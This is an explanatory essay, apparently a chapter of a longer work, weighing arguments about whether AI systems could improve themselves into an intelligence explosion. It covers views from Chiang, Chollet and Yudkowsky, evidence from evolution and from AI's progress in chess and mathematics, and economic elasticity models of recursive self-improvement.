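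The science fiction author Ted Chiang made a related objection in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says the essay argues against the fear that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang observes that plenty of people have IQs of 130, and some have 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating an intelligence above one's own.

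This slightly overstates how little anyone can do to improve another person's mind. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. Average scores also rose over the twentieth century, although Walsh stresses that the rise was slow. Still, Chiang is right that nobody knows how to redesign a brain. That limit is only weak evidence about machines, because their designers can add parts, replace the learning method or start again from scratch.

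Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very fast programs. She has to translate it with her old compiler, so the new one runs slowly. She then uses the new compiler to translate its own code and gets a version that also runs fast. The program has, in a sense, improved itself. But if she translates the code again with the fast version, she gets an identical copy, because the compiler can speed up code but can't produce a better method of compiling.

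So self-improvement can plateau after one round, even when nothing outside the program limits it. Whether AI research would plateau in the same way depends on whether the machines can improve the method as well as apply it. A machine that does original research can at least try to improve its method, which the compiler can't do.

### Nobody designs an AI alone

Chollet made a broader case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), noting that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He thinks this is because a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's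 conveyor belt and expecting more goods to come out. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time, but thinks that such an AI will be no more able than an individual human to build something greater than itself.

In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky asks why this reasoning wouldn't also show that humans can't do much more than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no human can walk on the Moon. He also argues that people all have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can infer little about a mind with a hundred times as much brain from the modest difference between Einstein and everyone else.

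Yudkowsky then gives cases where a single mind has beaten a large group. In an online chess game, Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who jointly chose their moves with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because people exchange ideas through slow speech. His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He asks why building an AI should be different.

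AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who had won each one, but an AI researcher often has to train a large system to find out whether an idea works. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by guessing that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, AI might progress only fifty times faster. Even a much smaller speed-up would refute Chollet's statement that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

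Chollet is still right that civilisation as a whole does the designing, and this affects both of Walsh's doubts. A superhuman machine looks easier to build, because thousands of researchers with inherited mathematics and modern chips can do things that no individual could. But runaway growth looks harder to start, because machines would have to match the whole field before they could take over the designing. Chollet's observation doesn't rule this out, since machines could work in large numbers and would inherit the same mathematics and chips.

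### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann proposed that machines above a critical size can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can only build simpler ones. He was trying to reconcile two observations he described in the 1949 lectures printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Living things have descended from much simpler ancestors. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as the rules for assembling it, which suggests that each generation should be simpler than the last.

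He had explained how a machine could reproduce itself in a lecture the year before, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The machine floats among a large supply of simple parts and has three components:

- A constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe.
- A copier, which duplicates any set of instructions.
- A controller, which has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the instructions, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

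If the instructions describe these three components, the machine makes a complete copy of itself. The copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, so they don't need to include a description of themselves, which would need to include another, and so on forever. A system can therefore contain its own blueprint, despite what Pugh's joke might suggest, though it may not understand the blueprint.

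According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution, and he considered bare self-copying trivial, since crystals also do it. If a random change alters part of the instructions without damaging the copying process, the machine's descendants inherit the change. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he hoped this process would produce complex automata that could solve real problems.

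This shows that simpler things can produce more complex ones, but not that humans can design a superior mind. In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann said that a larger and more complex product needs longer instructions, which someone has to provide. Even a workshop that can make anything from a drawing needs someone to supply the drawing. In evolution, mutation produces new instructions and natural selection keeps the ones that work, but AI researchers have to find theirs some other way.

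The threshold is also far below the human level. The single-celled ancestors of humans must already have been above it, because their descendants became more complex. That increase was slow, taking more than three billion years to produce people. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also said that the idea would remain vague until someone defined "complication", by which he meant roughly the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do. Nobody has since found a similar critical size for intelligence.

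### Design without understanding

Evolution produced human minds through a process that involved no understanding. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, because long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible way to get machines that can create smarter machines.

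Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to replay evolution on a computer. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover other animals. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. (By their own figures, the lower number should be nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contests between parasites and immune systems, but couldn't say how much computing this would save.

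AI developers found a method that needs less computation. In machine learning, people choose a network's general structure, a large set of examples and a measure of error. The computer makes a prediction, calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network has skills that nobody wrote into it. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, a language model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running even 10³¹ operations a second for a year would take 3 × 10³⁸ operations, over ten trillion times as many.

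GPT-4 shows how far a designer can get without a theory of intelligence, although it is not a full substitute for a human mind, and it learned from text written by people, so its designers were building on what evolution and culture had already produced. People also brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Willison (2018) quotes an article that compares AI researchers to medieval alchemists, in which Chollet complains that they rely on "folklore and magic spells". The complaint was fair, but the field still made enormous progress.

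People can design things they don't understand by trial and error, but only if they have a reliable way to recognise success. Brewers could taste the beer, and AI developers can measure prediction errors or check whether a program runs. A better AI researcher is harder to recognise if its ideas take months to test, or if its judges are less able than it is.

### What if Earth was lucky?

Inferring from evolution that intelligence is fairly easy to produce also has a problem. Suppose the universe has a trillion planets with life, and one theory implies that half of them produce a civilisation, while another implies that only one in a billion does.

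| | Easy theory | Hard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given planet with life produces a civilisation | 1 in 2 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected number of civilisations | 500 billion | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that find evolution succeeded on their own planet | all of them | all of them |

Finding ourselves on Earth doesn't shift the odds towards the easy theory, because we could only have started on a planet where evolution had succeeded, just as Carter's small trap could only catch mice. Every civilisation in the table makes the same observation, so if you began with even odds, they stay even. If you instead picked a planet with life at random and found a civilisation there, the odds would shift towards the easy theory by a factor of 500 million. Shulman and Bostrom's own hard theory is far more extreme, with intelligence on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

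This answer follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the rival self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with more observers like you. The easy theory implies 500 million times as many civilisations, so this assumption restores the original factor.

The self-indication assumption would solve the problem for arguments from evolution, but it leads to extraordinary confidence. Even if all the biological evidence favoured the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, so it's better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the answer.

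### Clever octopuses and hard steps

Observers don't need other intelligent species on their planet, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that they will find any. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which bats use to find their way by sound. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of the planets with observers. Once you find it on Earth, the 100 per cent theory becomes a hundred times as likely as the 1 per cent theory.

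Complex learning and tool use also evolved separately in several animal lines, so they can't have required extraordinary luck each time, once there were nervous systems to build on. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and some ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and may be comparable to great apes in several abilities.

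However, these animals and humans all inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, perhaps by a lucky accident. Their wormlike ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made clever brains easier to evolve later. None of the other species reached the human level, so they provide little evidence about how hard the last step was. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides: human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the step from animals such as crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extendible type of brain.

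The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence isn't strong evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to develop technology tends to prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of tool user.

Timing provides some further evidence. Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Earth is about 80 per cent of the way through its habitable period, since the Sun will probably make it too hot for life in a little over a billion years. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, they finish this early on about 0.8^*n* of the planets where they all happen in time.

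That probability is 51 per cent for three steps and 21 per cent for seven, which matches a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. It falls to about 1 per cent for twenty steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So if the model is right, human evolution did not require hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

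But a single unlikely step would be enough to make intelligence extremely hard to evolve. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which ordinary evolution gradually improved one part of the mind, while another, very complex part appeared suddenly by sheer luck somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. Neither the intelligence of octopuses nor the timing of evolution is evidence against this model. The evidence therefore makes it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but doesn't rule it out.

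Engineers might manage a step that was nearly impossible for evolution. Yudkowsky points out that no animal has steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, but people build skyscrapers out of steel. Engineers might also fail at a step that evolution managed, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to experiment on. Shulman and Bostrom note that the argument from evolution always needs a further premise about how good engineers are, which can't be drawn from the history of life.

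### What people had built by 2026

By December 2026, engineers had built machines that surpass people at much intellectual work, including parts of mathematics and programming. They did this without understanding their own brains or fully understanding the machines. Pugh's joke and Chiang's comparison with IQ are therefore poor reasons to think that humans can't build a superhuman machine. Nobody has yet built one that is better than people at everything, but there is much less reason for Walsh's doubt about this than there was in 2016.

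This success also suggests that human-level design ability can be enough to build something better than its designers, at least at many kinds of work. But the designers were a whole field of people, who could build on decades of earlier research and train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing.

We don't yet know whether such machines can set off runaway growth. AI now helps to build its successors, so people no longer have to reach any threshold unaided, but this help doesn't guarantee an explosion. In the example at the start of this section, the machine at 130 also helped, and the series still stopped at 150. A comparison with human performance can't distinguish a series that will stop at 150 from one that will pass 200, since both pass 100 first.

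## What happens when machines pass human level at particular tasks?

Machines have already passed humans at many separate tasks. If the human level were a special point, progress might speed up there because machines began to drive their own improvement, or slow down because something ran out. It also matters how long machines take to cross the human range, from a weak human performer to the best in the world. According to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the width of this range determines how much time people have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that can threaten human survival.

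### Are Einstein and the village idiot neighbours?

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew the scale of intelligence as people usually picture it, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, and a large empty space to their right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who saw the picture at a conference in 2006, thought Einstein should be far to the right.

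The essay is mostly about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's, and doesn't say how long AI developers would need to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Many people also concluded that it would take almost no time. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that this doesn't follow. Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. An amateur whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might expect it to be very fast soon. But the slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already in it. The home-made car has none of that design work, and might need two centuries of it.

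Some differences between people may likewise be faults in a shared design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would vary in intelligence even if the design itself were very hard to improve. Grace also mentions that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed "dead-human-level" long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

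This makes the similarity of human brains poor evidence about how hard it is for engineers to cross the human range, though it doesn't prove that the range is wide. A reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better instances of one design. She replied that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has built, so it would be strange for researchers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. That was reasonable in 2015, but language models turned out to be a partial exception. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't. A developer with a design like that can cross part of the human range just by spending more money.

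People's results vary a lot. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, from a research project Grace co-founded, cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop, and their effects multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better at each of eight abilities will be 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as productive. So Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, since two people can be similar in design and still achieve very different amounts.

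### Decades in board games, three years in vision

For each task it studied, AI Impacts tried to find the year when a program first played about as well as a human beginner and the year when one first passed the best human.

| Task | Level with beginners | Level with or past the best | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
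| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases the 1956 date on a television demonstration and its supposed effect on IBM's share price. The program Chinook became draughts champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Grace notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that data on early Go programs are poor because the programs rarely entered tournaments.

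The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection researchers use to test image recognition. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), the beginners were five untrained people, and the best human was one trained volunteer with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, so someone with more practice might make fewer errors. The three-year crossing was also only on this test, and people still beat such programs at recognising objects in real applications, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024).

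The video game StarCraft fits the slower pattern. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level. Backgammon also took about twenty years, as Grace wrote in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015).

Chess has the best record of what happened around human level. The table uses ratings from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and, for 1984, from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

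| Period | Rating of the best program (Elo) | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |

The 1957 figure has no clear source, but the others come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Programs overtook the highest-rated human in 2006 and then kept improving at a slightly slower pace. This isn't surprising, because programmers used faster chips and better ways of searching through moves both before and after that point, and neither depends on how well people play.

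These cases may exaggerate the time that a more general machine would need. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that the best chess players may simply be much better trained than everyone else. If so, the decades machines took to go from beginner to champion don't measure the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein. Grace also noted that doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points, whereas she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. The human range in chess covers some 2,100 points, so crossing it would take between 35 and 70 doublings at the first rate but only seven at the second. Her estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from small differences in brain size between people, but it shows how much the crossing time could depend on the method of improvement.

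### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

AI improved much faster at mathematics than at chess. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published in August 2026, leading models had struggled with arithmetic three years earlier. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A year later, AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well.

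The organisation Epoch AI runs a much harder test called FrontierMath. Its top level, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 per cent. In September 2026, the Chinese news outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. By the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100 per cent in a run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

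The Elo scale gives a rough idea of how fast this is. A rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent multiplies the odds of solving a problem about 760-fold, and the same increase in the odds of beating a fixed chess opponent would be worth about 1,150 points. Even at their fastest, chess programs took about twenty years to gain that much. The comparison is loose, partly because the test changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to many of the problems, but that doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25 per cent of those it had.

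Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), however, explains that the Olympiad results of 2025 did not necessarily mean AI would make important strides in research, because research problems, unlike test problems, don't have known answers. Within about a year, AI had made such strides. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results on open problems, which an internal version of Astra had found for roughly $2,000 worth of computing. In *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls AI "superhuman at advanced math". He also reports that OpenAI had tried other major problems and failed, and that the mathematician Levent Alpöge needed only a day to get five of the ten results from Fable, an Anthropic model. Some of this sudden progress came from people asking models questions nobody had asked them before.

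Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how often models fail, which a list of successes doesn't show. It covers 68 important problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with one attempt and $300 per problem, while four other models solved none. Further attempts, often with larger budgets, brought its total to five. The task was harder because the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

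Even so, the limits moved quickly. In August, a research version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis rose from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

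One family of general-purpose systems went from unreliable arithmetic to famous open problems in about three years. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, but he added that this had so far taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history.

### Could imitation hold machines at our level?

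Some people expect the opposite of a tipping point, with machines rising quickly to the human level and then stalling because language models learn from human text. A model begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. A perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes as faithfully as their insights. If a third of writers get some fact wrong, the model predicts best by giving the wrong version a probability of one third. Mediocre arguments are also far more common online than proofs by great mathematicians. Progress could then slow near the human level because the examples run out there.

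A model trained on human text can do better than the people who wrote it. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will be right wherever most writers are, so it avoids the scattered errors that each of them makes. Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Transcendence* (2024) with a model that learned chess from games by players rated up to 1000 and then played at about 1500. Choosing the most probable answer doesn't remove errors that most writers share. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a model predicting that text has to work out the factors from the product.

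Self-play removes the need for human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in May 2017 had started by studying human games. That October its developer, DeepMind, revealed AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet. AlphaGo Zero beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. At each turn it looks ahead and usually finds a better move than its first guess. It then adjusts itself to make its first guesses closer to the better moves, and looking ahead from better guesses turns up better moves again. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program can keep learning long after it plays too well for any human to correct.

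Developers do something similar with language models when a computer can check the answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program marks them, and training makes the reasoning in the correct ones more likely. A model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts will still produce about ten correct solutions in a thousand, whether or not a person has ever written one. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, so developers need hard problems that it can sometimes solve. Checking also helps without further training. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean rejects the faulty ones. The system solved nine open Erdős problems.

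The results in mathematics show that machines don't plateau at the human level in every kind of work. But answers are easier to check in mathematics than almost anywhere else. Developers can't grade a business strategy or a novel in a second. They have to rely on human judgement or wait years for results, so learning by imitating people may hold machines back for longer in such work.

### Uneven ability and the missing milestone

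A machine's skills improve at different rates, and AI researchers call the resulting uneven pattern "jagged". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks this pattern could last a long time even within mathematics (Epoch AI, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*).

A system can be far above humans at one task and far below them at another, so it passes a separate human level for each task rather than a single one, and the dates can be decades apart. This also makes graphs of rising "intelligence" suspect. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the quantity that grows exponentially can't be intelligence unless all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale.

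The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of AI capability is comparable to the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had immediate effects. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and they expect nothing dramatic to happen on the day a company announces it. A system might satisfy many definitions of AGI and still fail at ordinary jobs. Before the economy changed much, businesses would also have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers.

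Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden abundance or mass unemployment, but it matters less for self-improvement. An AI company can use its own model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will be rapid for a separate reason, which is that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might lead to unbounded speed-ups. They recommend early warning systems for it, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since we could have AGI and be far from recursive self-improvement, or the other way round.

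In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk, Narayanan also said that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count as evidence against his view. The move from Olympiad puzzles to open problems is a step towards this, but a computer can still check a proof, so there is clearer evidence that models can do harder work than that they can do more open-ended work.

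Even if every skill improves smoothly, their combined output may not. Suppose a research project has ten equally long tasks that must be done in sequence, and a machine works a hundred times as fast as a person on any task it has mastered.

| Tasks the machine can do | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 100 |

The first skill makes the project about 10 per cent faster, and the last makes it eleven times faster. The last skill need not be difficult or impressive, and might just be noticing that a result is too good to be true. It has this effect only because the lack of it was holding up the rest of the project. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right that no general level of ability is a milestone, even if one late skill can be decisive for a particular kind of work. In practice the jump would probably be smaller, because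 machines would help people with the tenth task before they could do it alone.

### Why chess programs didn't start an explosion

The full crossings in the AI Impacts table took between about three years, for mathematics, and about half a century. This is evidence against a machine going from village idiot to Einstein within a week, at least while people do most of the work of improving it. As AI Impacts also notes, past crossing times are less informative about a future in which recursive self-improvement drives progress.

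People wrote each new chess program, and other people made the chips faster. Rybka, which passed the best human rating in 2006, was no better at writing chess programs than a 1957 program that played like a beginner. Someone who firmly believed in an intelligence explosion would still have predicted a smooth rise in chess ratings, so the smooth rise isn't evidence against an explosion.

The speed of progress in mathematics isn't good evidence for an explosion either. AI companies were spending far more on computing every year, and their researchers had learned to train models on problems with checkable answers. Each of these changes could produce rapid progress without any help from the models, and test scores alone don't distinguish between these causes.

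Progress in mathematics may still contribute indirectly to self-improvement. Mowshowitz argues that much of AI research can be checked much as proofs can, since anyone who speeds up a piece of software can measure the gain. If so, the training that made models good at proofs could also make them good at parts of AI research. It would help less with ideas that developers can test only by training a large model.

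## What condition must hold for self-improvement to sustain itself?

Self-improvement sustains itself only when each improvement helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Machines can surpass people at many tasks without meeting this condition, if people still do all the work of improving them. Economists and computer scientists have expressed the condition mathematically, with no term for human intelligence. On their account, the tipping point depends on the research process, and machines could reach it below, at or above the human level.

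### Shrinking gains can lead almost anywhere

AI researchers have often found big improvements early and then struggled to add to them, so Walsh expects the gains from self-improvement to shrink. If each gain is half the one before, as in his example, the total levels off. But shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in Yampolskiy's sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which passes 10 with its 12,367th term.

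Neither series specifies how long each term takes. If each term took a year, Yampolskiy's sum would need more than twelve thousand years to reach 10. If the first term took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the sum would pass every number within two years. Progress can also slow down when the gains never shrink. If a machine gains one point in the first year and each further point takes twice as long as the one before, it will have gained only ten points after 1,023 years.

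Ord calls the time each round of the self-improvement loop takes the generation time. He shows that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, capability is still finite at every date, however large the gains. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently last three months or more. However, developers can also improve a finished model without repeating the whole run.

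Walsh also worries about what the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". The better scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress, so the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better. Yampolskiy replies that a better machine may also make more important discoveries, in which case the returns need not diminish. Both effects are possible, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

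### The elasticity condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) weigh these effects against each other. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, better algorithms made it about 700 times quicker to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2.

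Suppose efficiency stands at 100 on some scale and researchers add 10 points a year, a growth rate of 10 per cent. When efficiency reaches 200, they have to add 20 points a year to keep the growth rate at 10 per cent. Adding 16 would slow growth to 8 per cent, and adding 25 would raise it to 12.5 per cent.

Growth therefore speeds up if a 1 per cent rise in the efficiency that researchers have already reached, with other inputs fixed, raises the yearly gain in efficiency by more than 1 per cent. In economic terms, the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to existing efficiency must be above one.

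Existing efficiency affects new gains in two ways. Researchers start from the algorithms they already have, which helps them, but they have also used up the easiest ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that this direct elasticity is well below one, so steady growth takes more and more research effort. AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which efficient algorithms produce more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They multiply the elasticities of the two steps in this loop and add the direct effect:

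total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on new gains)

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly raises the yearly gain by 0.2 per cent. It also makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the yearly gain by 0.25 per cent. The loop through capability adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent, so the total is 0.7 per cent and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1 per cent of capability raises the yearly gain by 0.55 per cent, the loop adds 1.1 per cent, the total is 1.3 per cent, and growth speeds up.

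The table shows how long efficiency takes to double in each case, if the first doubling takes 12 months and the elasticity stays the same.

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years | Growth gradually fizzles out |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Growth is exponential |
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years | Acceleration sustains itself |

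Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in every row, so a total below one doesn't mean progress stops. The table holds human labour and computing power fixed. In practice, better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, which adds further feedback loops. These loops could accelerate a company's progress even if better algorithms alone were not enough.

If the elasticity stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 5.3 years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Self-sustaining acceleration can be much milder. In Ord's example, a system's capability *A* grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*. The elasticity is always above one but approaches one as *A* rises, so growth keeps speeding up without becoming infinite by any date.

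Good called the explosion unquestionable, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that new ideas can get harder to find faster than the designers improve.

### Three factors that researchers could measure

It is hard to measure each of these elasticities separately. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by assuming that human researchers, automated researchers and computing power for experiments combine into a single quantity, research effort. Acceleration then sustains itself if the product of three factors is above one:

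- The return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were steady.
- The percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent.
- The percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose efficiency has grown by 4 per cent a year and research effort by 5 per cent, so the return to research is 0.8. If the other factors are 0.5 and 2, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent, and so on. These gains, including the first, add up to 5 per cent, much as the ideas in Turing's subcritical minds add up to a finite total. If AI becomes more useful in research and the factor of 0.5 rises to 0.75, the product is 1.2 and each gain leads to a larger one.

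Intelligence has no agreed unit, but this product doesn't depend on which one is used. If a new scale doubles the percentage gain for every improvement in AI, the last factor doubles and the middle one halves, so the product stays the same. Someone still has to find out how much research effort a better AI adds. In a note published by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

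### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same condition by asking whether the effects of a small improvement grow or fade over successive rounds of development. The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one in epidemiology for how many people each patient infects:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share of the gain that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

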